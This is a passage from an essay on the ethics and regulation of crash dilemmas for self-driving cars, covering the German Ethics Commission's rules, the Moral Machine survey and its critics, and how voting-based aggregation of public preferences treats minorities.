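Bracanović also objects that the state would be using people merely as means, which Kant thought not even God may do. He imagines a machine that freezes time before a crash so that a committee of experts can decide whether to sacrifice the pedestrians or the passengers. He argues that the committee would still be using the victims merely as means, because it would not consult them. Because people make the decision in this example, it counts against the view that the problem is letting machines decide. But, as with the pizza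 courier, harming people without their consent is not the same as using them.

Redirecting a car is therefore more like steering Foot's tram than like the surgeon's killing, because the surgeon, unlike the tram driver, can avoid killing anyone. The analogy does not cover a car that rams a cyclist to slow itself down, or one that joins a crash it could have stayed out of. A rule of minimising harm would allow both, so a legislature that relied on the analogy would have to add exceptions to the rule.

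In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) rejects the defence that legislators, who are not driving, only let people die if they make no rule. He points out that ignoring a technical possibility of saving lives also needs a justification. He argues that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, obliges states to reduce fatal risks. In his view, this duty makes minimising harm important, possibly even where it means weighing lives against each other.

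### Losing autonomy to the state

Another objection, from Bracanović, is that a mandatory setting would suspend people's capacity to make moral decisions exactly where they might need it most. He adds that norms prescribed and enforced by the state are not really moral norms, so a deontologist could call the setting "a negation of ethics".

That goes too far, because the state also forbids murder and drunk driving, and people can still have their own moral reasons for avoiding them. A passenger also has little autonomy to lose in a crash, since she is not driving. If neither she nor the state sets the rule, the manufacturer will. Kirchmair thinks that companies and private individuals may not make such decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. He would bar carmakers from putting the safety of a car's owners first, as a Mercedes representative once announced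 the company would do.

The objection has more force when the rule would kill the passenger. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a German ethics commission, describes a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or risk the children's lives. In an automated car, the programmer or the machine would make this choice, perhaps even correctly, but it would no longer be the driver's. The Commission feared that the state would be paternalistic if it prescribed the "correct" course.

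The worry about requiring cars to save the greater number is that it could force passengers to sacrifice themselves for others. "Paternalistic" is an odd word for this, because paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. A passenger who knows the rule and rides anyway has at least accepted the risk, if she has a real alternative. A legal duty to use fully automated transport, which the Ethics Commission also considered ethically questionable, would remove much of this consent. Pedestrians cannot consent in this way, since they cannot easily stay off the streets.

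Citizens might instead consent together, by voting to give up some autonomy in return for safer roads. Bracanović replies that a majority can be wrong, and that a referendum cannot settle the ethics of crashes any more than it could settle that of capital punishment. But a state needs to adopt a rule, or decide to have none, even while people disagree. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* reports Himmelreich's view that this makes crash programming a social choice, which requires a compromise that society broadly accepts rather than one person's answer to a trolley case. The article agrees that acceptance is necessary but sees no clear reason why a solution based on moral principles could not gain it. A vote could authorize the legislature to impose the greater-number rule, though the losing side could still think the rule wrong. Bonnefon and colleagues also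 found that few of the Americans they surveyed wanted such a law, so its supporters might not win the vote.

### Fear of the rule

Utilitarians have their own reasons to hesitate. Most reject the killing in room 306, and Bracanović collects three of their explanations. A rule utilitarian such as Richard Brandt could object that a rule allowing such killings might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would distrust doctors and avoid hospitals. A follower of R. M. Hare, who wanted people to rely on simple rules in everyday life, could say that doctors would often misjudge whom to kill. Peter Singer emphasises the anxiety of people who know that someone might kill them at any moment.

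Bracanović expects a mandatory setting to cause similar terror and distress. He argues that it would be worse than the hospital case in one respect, since a perfect match for five patients almost never turns up, while nearly everyone is in traffic every day. But being in traffic rarely means being in a dilemma case. Singer's point also supports a mandatory setting, because people have less reason to worry if fewer people like them die. Bracanović anticipates this reply and answers that one could defend the survival lottery in the same way, yet people would still find it terrifying. He adds that they may care less about statistics than about protecting their families.

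He offers no evidence that people would be afraid, and says his aim is conceptual. American surveys found a reluctance to buy the cars, which is much milder than terror. Because this reluctance could delay safer cars, a rule utilitarian might take it seriously and support a compromise. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* suggests one in which cars protect their passengers more than other people, but save the others when this will clearly save more lives.

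Hare's worry about misjudgment also applies to cars, although their errors would not come from grudges. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always tell how many people are involved, so a car required to save the greater number could miscount and save the smaller group.

Bracanović also imagines a later version of the setting that considers people's health, age, profession, children and criminal record. He thinks the public would find this profiling intimidating, especially if nobody could explain the software's choices. A legislature could ban the use of such factors. But someone who wants to minimise harm has a reason to include at least age, since a child who dies usually loses more years of life than a pensioner. A rule utilitarian can justify the ban on the grounds that profiling would cause fear and abuse. A deontologist would consider this the wrong reason, because it would no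 longer apply if the public stopped minding the profiling.

### The motorcyclist's helmet

Rules can also change how people behave before any crash. Suppose a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected harm steers towards that rider. Riders might then stop wearing helmets. Similarly, a car programmed to hit the sturdier of two vehicles penalises people for buying safe ones. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, lists such perverse incentives among the main problems of programming cars to minimise injuries, alongside fairness and higher risks for particular groups.

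In an invented example of how a rule utilitarian would approach this, a country has 90,000 motorcyclists who wear helmets. A helmet reduces a rider's yearly risk of dying in an ordinary crash from 8 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Once a year, a car has to choose between hitting a rider with a helmet, who would have a 40% chance of dying, and one without, who would have a 60% chance. Steering towards the rider with the helmet saves an average of 0.2 lives a year. If 667 of the riders with helmets, fewer than 1%, stop wearing them because of this, about 0.2 more of them die each year in ordinary crashes, which cancels the gain.

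A rider who calculated the risks would keep her helmet on, because it lowers her annual risk of death by 300 in a million, while the car's rule raises it by only about 4 in a million (0.4 deaths divided among 90,000 riders). So the incentive is dangerous only if riders overreact to it, which they well might after a widely reported crash. A rule utilitarian could reasonably require cars to ignore helmets, since this would cause at most 0.2 additional deaths a year and remove the risk of many more. It would also avoid penalizing careful riders unfairly, although a utilitarian would consider that a side benefit.

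Not every incentive is bad. A car that counts heads also gives people a reason to share rides.

A rule utilitarian would answer all these objections by taking them into account when choosing the rule. The legislature would compare policies by their total effects, including fear, mistakes and changed behaviour, and might require cars to save the greater number while ignoring helmets, age and profession. The car's utilitarian computation would then be deliberately incomplete. Legislators would accept that the car might sometimes choose the manoeuvre with more expected harm, because they had judged that the policy would save more people in the long run.

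### What the German Ethics Commission decided

The most influential official attempt to answer these questions came from the Ethics Commission that the German transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. They agreed on twenty rules. Two sentences in rule 9 seem to contradict each other. The first makes it "prohibited to offset victims against one another". The second allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", even though a car programmed this way will sometimes injure one person to avoid injuring three.

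The Commission tried to reconcile the two by distinguishing a rule made in advance from a decision about known people. Programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure", because the rule would then have been in everyone's interest when it was made, including that of the people it later killed. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

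The Commission also had to deal with the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, as it would by shooting down a hijacked plane. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, explains how programming a car differs in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich. He says the plane contains real people whom the authorities can identify, while a programmer does not know who the victims will be.

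Kirchmair also separates rules from decisions, but criticises the Commission for treating a criminal-law case as the trolley problem. In 1951, the lawyer Hans Welzel described a runaway freight car that would kill many people on a passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel asked whether a court should punish the official afterwards. As Kirchmair argues, answering that question does not settle what a legislature should require of every car beforehand. The Commission observed in rule 8 that a driver who kills one person to save several others has acted unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and that such judgments are hard to program.

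The distinction between rules and decisions does not fully remove the contradiction. A programmer may not know who will die, but she knows that somebody will, and when the car carries out her rule, it kills a particular person. The Commission held that killing by an autonomous system is always a wrong, but that manufacturers are not liable if they have done everything reasonable to minimise the risk. It compared such a death to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. But unlike that airbag, which has malfunctioned, a car that kills one person to save three has done what its makers intended.

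The condition of equal risk reduction is also so strict that, taken literally, it would rule out nearly every program that reduces the number of victims. It fails for the cleaner who walks home alone and for anyone else whose place in traffic is at all unusual.

Other parts of the report narrow the permission further. People involved in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties", so a car may not swerve into a bystander on the pavement to save its four passengers. The state also may not oblige passengers to die for others. Lütge concludes that a car facing a child on a cliff road should brake as hard as it can, since programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver. For the taxi with failed brakes, these limits would rule out swerving onto the pavement or into the wall, so the five people on the crossing would die.

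In the remaining cases, the car already threatens everyone concerned, as when it is sliding towards six people and can miss either five of them or one. The Commission thought it would "appear reasonable" here to require the course that kills the fewest people, but its members could not fully agree and recommended further study. Lütge would also consider how severe the injuries are, so that a car would graze several people rather than kill one.

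The two sentences in rule 9 are consistent if the second covers only such cases, or programs that actually make everyone safer, but not if it permits a general rule of saving the greater number. The Commission left this unresolved, and its rules became the basis for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

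## What answers to simulated dilemmas measure

When experts disagree, a government can ask the public. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports that the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, speaking of the German commission's work, found it "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences". He had already helped to build a website that collected the public's answers to simulated dilemmas. These are dilemma cases presented in words, pictures or virtual reality so that researchers can record how people judge or react to them.

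### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) showed each visitor two pictures of a crash and asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" In one scenario, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

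The researchers did not select participants. They launched the site in June 2016, hoping it would go viral, and later translated it into nine more languages. Visitors could share a summary of their choices on social networks, including the character they had spared most often. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The software drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of characters. In every dilemma, it also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

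This random variation let the researchers separate the nine factors by a method called conjoint analysis. For each factor, they estimated an "average marginal component effect". The effect for age is

$$P(\text{young characters spared}) - P(\text{old characters spared})$$

averaged over all the other factors. The averaging matters because young characters might otherwise seem popular only because they happened to be crossing legally more often.

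| Visitors tended to spare | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| The larger group over the smaller | 0.51 |
| The young over the old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of high social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit people over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever was not in the car's path | 0.06 |

Because one group died in every dilemma, an effect of 0.49 means that the young survived in about 75% of the dilemmas that set them against the old, and an effect of 0.12 means that women survived in about 56% of those that set them against men. The result for women could arise because everyone leaned slightly towards them, or because 12% of visitors always saved them while the rest ignored gender. The average is the same in both cases, but the two populations would react very differently to a law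 on the subject.

The characters that visitors spared most, compared with an ordinary adult, were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Criminals ranked below dogs but above cats. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall says it is unethical to put dogs before criminals.

Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, men also preferred to spare women, but less strongly than women did.

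Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

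Visitors from Eastern countries favoured the young much less than other visitors did. Those from Southern countries favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled all nine effects to a common spread, so a small difference on a weak preference could count as much as a large difference on a strong one. The clusters therefore differ mostly in how strong the preferences are; visitors from nearly every country favoured women, for example.

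Some of the variation follows local conditions. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from more unequal countries more strongly favoured high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car programmed with a country's preferences would protect poor people less where they are already worst off.

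The researchers wrote that policymakers should know the public's preferences but need not follow them, and warned of a strong backlash when an autonomous vehicle sacrifices a child. Bonnefon later explained that they had included social status and fitness partly to make it obvious that nobody should program a car to follow the results.

### Offering equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no option to say that cars should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this omission had produced many of the preferences it recorded.

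In the first study, 2,352 people from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain answered policy questions, each about a single factor. Half had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

When respondents had to choose which group to save, their answers favoured the same groups as the Moral Machine's. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, most did so on almost every question. For example, 87.7% chose to save women when they had to pick a sex, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered. The share favouring people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% with the third option, according to Hölzer.

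The figures for gender show how forcing a choice can make a weak preference look strong. Someone who hardly cares whether a victim is a man or a woman still has to choose, and if nearly everyone leans slightly the same way, the result is a large majority. Bigman and Gray point out that a survey that forced people to choose between black and white victims might find a racial bias, but this would not mean that anyone wanted racist cars on the road.

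The third option in the first study was the only one that did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die if they chose it. A second study, of 843 Americans, therefore reworded the option as deciding whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

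In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

The original team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They noted that one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They also argued that Moral Machine visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done so, the measured effect of age would have been close to zero.

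That is a good reply about age. A visitor who always kept the car on course would have contributed nothing to the age effect, so an effect of 0.49 means that many people did use age when they could have avoided it. It does not show that they wanted a law requiring cars to do the same.

The team also had unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each factor, that visitors could adjust after their 13 decisions. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. On gender and fitness, the most common position was equality. Social status was the only factor on which people's slider positions clearly contradicted their earlier choices, because people who had tended to save high-status characters now said status should not count.

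However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices just made, rather than at the midpoint. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may not have wanted to contradict themselves. This could explain why visitors still favored the young on the sliders, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equality.

### The disputed 81.6%

Saving more lives was the only preference that persisted in both of Bigman and Gray's studies when participants could choose equal treatment, but researchers disagree about the results of the second study. In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% of participants in that study chose to save more lives, while 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer replies that the figures "appear to be reversed". On his reading of the study's supplement, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives,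 which would undermine a central claim of the book.

Paulo and Kirchmair are right. The supplement contains a different error: its table swaps the figures for saving fewer lives and saving more, but the 17.9% for equality is correct. Bigman confirmed the swap to Paulo and colleagues, who reported it in a note to their 2024 chapter.

The published articles fit this correction. In the first study, 39.7% chose equality on the question about numbers. Bigman and Gray wrote that lawfulness was the only substantial departure from those earlier results. They would hardly have written that if equality on numbers had risen from 39.7% to 81.6%. Awad and colleagues compared the two tables and found that equality answers had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, a range that includes the 21.8-point fall from 39.7% to 17.9%.

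Most participants wanted the decision to depend on numbers. The share was 60.0% under the more attractive wording of the equality option and 81.6% under the other.

Paulo and Kirchmair go further and call saving the many one of the most dominant moral preferences worldwide. The worldwide evidence comes from the Moral Machine, which forced respondents to choose whom to save. Bigman and Gray let respondents choose to treat people equally, but surveyed only people in Britain and the United States. They also asked a very general question. Someone can agree that cars should save more people rather than fewer without agreeing that a car may mount the pavement and kill a bystander to do it, which the German commission ruled out. They may also oppose a law requiring cars to save more people, as many of the Americans in Bonnefon's earlier surveys did.

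### What an equal car would do

When a car has to hit either a man or a woman, it cannot follow an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want impartiality in such cases, meaning that personal characteristics do not influence the decision. Impartiality only excludes reasons based on those characteristics, so the car also needs a rule for what to do.

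The car could follow any of several impartial rules. It could stay on course, choose at random, alternate between the options from one crash to the next, or save the larger group. The choice of rule affects who dies. If a woman is ahead and a man is to the side, staying on course kills the woman, while choosing at random gives each of them a 50% chance of dying.

Sometimes one rule is not enough. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, which kills only the child, or right, which kills only the mother. Saving the most lives requires the car to swerve but does not determine which way. A random choice among all three paths might kill both people. The researchers suggest combining the rules, so that the car first excludes the path that kills two people and then chooses at random between the other two.

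In one study, 102 people faced dilemmas about age, gender and status. They could choose which of two people to save or leave the decision to an impartial rule, and each participant answered with all three of the rules tested. They chose the impartial option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. They chose it 90% of the time in dilemmas about gender and 74% in those about status, but only 41% in those about age.

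That last figure is well below what Bigman and Gray found. The share of answers favouring the young has varied enormously with the question:

| Design | Favour the young | Favour the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, pairs of pictures | About 75% of decisions | About 75% of decisions |
| Policy question with two options | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Third option: "treat equally" | 22.2% | 60.0% |
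| Third option: decide without considering the difference | 38.8% | 81.6% |
| Third option: a specific impartial rule | 58.8% | Not asked |

The samples also differ, and one had only 102 people, but sampling error cannot explain a range from 22% to 96%. In their reply, Awad and colleagues acknowledged that such methods may pick up "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". That seems to be the best description of the answers about age. Support for saving the larger group also depends on the wording, but it never falls below half in these studies.

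### Steering in virtual reality

People answering a questionnaire can think for as long as they like and do not have to steer. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues had 105 people drive a virtual car towards two obstacles, one in each lane. Each pair of obstacles was chosen at random from objects, animals and people, and the driver had to decide which one to hit. Drivers had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

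The researchers then fitted statistical models to the choices. The simplest kind gives every obstacle a single "value of life", $v$. Leaving aside any habit of favouring one lane, the probability of sparing obstacle A rather than B is

$$P(\text{spare } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

The probability is 50% if the values are equal and 88% if A's value is higher by 2. A more complicated model could estimate a separate probability for every pair, but for ten kinds of obstacle, that would take 45 numbers instead of ten.

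Simple models of this kind described the drivers' choices well. The values they assign to obstacles resemble the moral weights in a utilitarian computation, but a good fit does not make the drivers utilitarians, because a model of choices between single obstacles cannot show whether two lives of value 3 are worth more than one life of value 5.

In *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (2019), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues did vary the size of the groups. They put about 190 people in a similar virtual car, where the obstacles were human figures of different ages, alone or in groups. Some figures stood on a pavement, and in one condition drivers could sacrifice themselves. Drivers generally spared as many figures as they could, and the other factors had limited influence. The researchers concluded that the state should introduce a mandatory ethics setting.

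Both the title and the conclusion are too strong. Foot was not a utilitarian, but she also thought that a driver who must hit somebody should hit as few people as possible. A utilitarian and a follower of Foot would therefore steer the same way in most of these trials. Even if most drivers save the larger group, it still takes a moral argument to show that the law should require every car to do so.

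Virtual reality may affect people's answers less than its realism suggests. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld and other colleagues (2019) later ran two studies with six conditions, varying whether participants used virtual reality, how abstract the presentation was and how much time people had. Participants made similar moral choices in all conditions. Adding a third answer to a questionnaire seems to change the results far more than using virtual reality does.

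### Whether a reaction is a judgment

A person can normally give reasons for a moral judgment and is prepared to defend it. A turn of the wheel made within one second may not be a judgment of this kind, because it may depend on which figure the driver noticed first or which lane the car was already in. Sütfeld and colleagues found that drivers chose less consistently when they had only one second, and took this as an argument for letting algorithms decide. But if the fast choices are noisier, they are also a poor source of values for the algorithm.

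A quick reaction can still be valid, because people often see at once that something is wrong and can explain why later. A reasonable test is to show people the pattern in their choices and ask whether they stand by it. The Moral Machine's sliders came close to this. Visitors stood by their preference for larger groups but largely disowned their preference for high-status characters. They had made the original choices without time pressure, so unhurried choices can fail the test too.

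The virtual drivers also chose what to do in one crash, while a regulator chooses what all cars should do. Nyholm and Smids' point that planners and frightened drivers may deserve different standards applies here too. Someone might swerve to save a child and still not want cars to look for children before choosing whom to hit.

### Who answered

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part. They probably resembled internet users interested in driverless cars more than the general population. A sample of millions makes random error tiny but does not correct this bias.

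Countries with similar cultures gave similar answers, and reweighting the sample also supported the results. This is better evidence for the differences between countries than for the overall levels. If the same kind of person was overrepresented everywhere, the comparisons could be sound while every country's figure was too high. Some countries had barely 100 respondents and one had 448,125. Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries took part for an African cluster to emerge.

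Furey and Hill add that the pictures were ambiguous. One of them asked relatives to try the site, and the relatives disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient. Furey and Hill also object that the order of the cases can influence answers. Order effects should largely average out across millions of people, since the site gave different visitors different random dilemmas, but they may distort an individual visitor's summary.

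### Certain deaths and invisible traits

The Moral Machine's dilemmas assume that the car can identify everyone exactly and that everyone it hits dies. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they kept the project manageable.

They also leave out the comparisons a car's planner most needs. In the earlier example, the choice between braking and swerving depended on how bad a serious injury was compared with a death. Visitors to the Moral Machine never compared an injury with a death, or a 60% risk of death for each of two people with certain death for one. Utilitarians would multiply the numbers and conclude that the risk to two people is worse, but the public might not agree.

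According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect some of the traits used in the dilemmas, including age, gender and social status. A car programmed to favour doctors over homeless people would in practice sort them by their clothes. This supports Bigman and Gray's suggestion that cars can treat people equally by not detecting such features.

But a car that does not detect a trait may still treat people unequally. Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble picking up small objects, so children may be at a disadvantage even if the code never refers to age. People who rarely appear in the training data can be at a disadvantage too. Engineers can reduce this inequality but not eliminate it, and surveys about whom a car should save do not measure how much of it the public would accept.

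### Nothing at stake

In a simulated dilemma, a visitor clicks on a picture and nobody dies. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested how much this matters in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They told participants that five live mice were about to receive an electric shock and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants did not know that. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it, and individuals' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did in the mouse experiment.

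The result with mice may not apply to pedestrians, but it suggests that questionnaires may understate people's willingness to save the greater number. On other questions, real stakes may change people's answers less. Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz in which participants preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical dilemmas and in decisions with real incentives.

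### The case for simple dilemmas

Paulo and Kirchmair defend unrealistic cases as a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase from the philosopher James Robert Brown. A realistic crash has so many details that nobody could tell which one had produced a person's answer. In a chapter with Möck, they add that philosophers learn more from the difference between two answers than from one answer alone. The difference between people's answers about turning the trolley and about pushing the man off the footbridge needs explaining, even though neither case is likely to happen.

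The Moral Machine compares visitors' choices across simulated dilemmas on a huge scale. Its scenarios are equally unrealistic whether the person on the crossing is young or old, so the lack of realism cannot by itself explain why visitors treated the two differently. This is a strong defence of using the scenarios to find out whether age matters to people.

Answers to simulated dilemmas are weaker evidence when a missing detail would change how much a factor matters. A person might want to save a child rather than an adult when the picture clearly shows which is which, but reject that rule after learning that the car sometimes mistakes short adults for children. Hölzer accepts that simple cases can illustrate moral principles, but objects to basing practical recommendations on them while ignoring probabilities and injuries.

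The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues agree that majorities can be wrong, especially when they vote against a minority, as an elderly population might vote to sacrifice the young. But they deny that experts are clearly better judges. They quote Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of the cases.

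## Whether a car can learn moral values from those answers

If experts are not clearly better judges than the public, a carmaker could have its software learn moral weights from the public's answers instead. Three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to build a system that does this. Their paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), proposes that a car should do what society would choose, as the best available approximation of the right principles, because philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on what those principles are.

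They also cite a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views might give a better system than any one person's views, because individual mistakes would cancel out. The car is meant to use the vote only if there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no law specifying what to do.

### How the voting system works

The method has four steps.

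1. **Collect answers.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. They turned each outcome into a list of 23 numbers, which record whether the people at stake are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many characters there are in total.
2. **Fit a preference model for each person.** The model gives each visitor a list of weights $\beta$, one per feature, and values an outcome $x$ at the weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some randomness. The chance that the visitor prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is $\Phi(\beta \cdot (x - z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. That is 50% if the two outcomes have equal value, 84% if $x$ is better by 1 and 98% if it is better by 2. The software looks for the weights that make the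 visitor's actual answers most likely.
3. **Average the models.** The software averages each weight over all the visitors. It does this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. **Choose.** In a dilemma case, the car computes the weighted sum for each outcome it could bring about, using the average weights, and picks the highest.

The researchers call the last step voting, although nobody casts a ballot, and they justify the name with a theorem. If people's preferences follow the average model plus random variation, the outcome with the highest average value wins, or at least ties, under most common voting rules, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. So nobody has to decide which voting rule is fairest. But the voters in the theorem all share one set of weights and differ only by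 chance, while some real visitors held opposite views, which the third step averaged out.

In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each, the average model picked the same option as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, the figure was 95.1%. Averaging the models therefore nearly always gives the same choice as polling them all. These percentages do not measure how often the choice is morally right, or even how often the real visitors would have agreed with it. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that they could not test agreement with the visitors, because nobody knows what the visitors would have chosen together.

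The individual models are probably poor, because each visitor gave only about 14 answers and many different lists of 23 weights would fit those answers perfectly. In a test with invented voters and 20 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 88.2% of the time. Later work by Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that people's weights resemble one another, so that each person's model could be estimated using everyone's answers.

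The same approach worked better for a food charity in Pittsburgh. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that might receive donated food, and many answered up to 100 questions. Models of their preferences then predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These people knew the subject well, while Moral Machine visitors may have given each crash a few seconds' thought.

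### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60% of people give a feature, such as being a pedestrian, a weight of +1, and the other 40% give it −1. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. When the two sides of a dilemma differ only in this feature, a car using this average always spares the pedestrian, against the preference of the other 40%.

Suppose the minority reports −2 instead. The average becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and the minority wins every case. Averaging therefore rewards exaggeration. The majority can exaggerate too, and if it reports +2, the average rises to +0.4.

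Visitors to the Moral Machine gave answers rather than weights, but they could still exaggerate their preferences. In the model, someone with a weight of 1 spares the pedestrian in 84% of otherwise equal cases, and someone with a weight of 2 does so in 98%. A person who always spares the pedestrian therefore counts at least twice as much as one who does so 84% of the time, and a minority who never vary their answers could outvote a less consistent majority. The visitors had no reason to exaggerate, since no car was going to follow their answers, but campaigners would have one if the poll were binding.

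*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a version of the system in which this kind of exaggeration is impossible. Everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, so people can change only their relative sizes. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and the members of each group agree with one another.

Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and it does worse the more the groups disagree. Their formulas give the following results for minorities of 20% and 40%:

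| Share of all dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputed cases won by a 20% minority | Disputed cases won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 39% |
| Half | 16% | 37% |
| Five sixths | 6% | 26% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The example with the pedestrian belongs in the bottom row, because the two groups had exactly opposite weights.

If people may misreport their weights, the majority can always find a report that makes the average match its own true preferences, whatever the minority reports. So in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. With a 40% minority, there is no stable outcome when the groups disagree on more than about 77% of dilemmas, and each group keeps changing its report in response to the other. Feffer and colleagues argue that group members would not need to conspire,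 as long as they knew the average and the sizes of the groups.

They consider two replacements for the average. The first is the median of each weight. In their two-group model, nobody then gains by lying, but the majority wins everything even when everyone is honest. The second is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying here either, and the minority wins its exact share on average. Economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance, and it would be hard to explain to a bereaved family.

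A minority may not always deserve to win cases in proportion to its size, though. If 10% of people wanted cars to hit foreigners first, they should win none. Protection matters most when the majority's rule would endanger the minority itself, as when a young population votes on whether to spare the old.

### A veto for minorities

A minority could instead have the power to block the policies it finds worst. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which policies a society should permit, and leave the choice among the permitted ones for later. Under their basic rule, 20% of the voters can block a policy if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than 80% of the available policies to it.

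This rule lets through some very unpopular policies, because people who dislike a policy may have nothing else in common and so never form a blocking group. The researchers prefer a second rule, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the policy. If 20% oppose a policy and 80% approve, the group can block its worst quarter (20/80). If 40% oppose it and 60% approve, the group can block its worst two thirds. No policy passes with less than half the population's approval.

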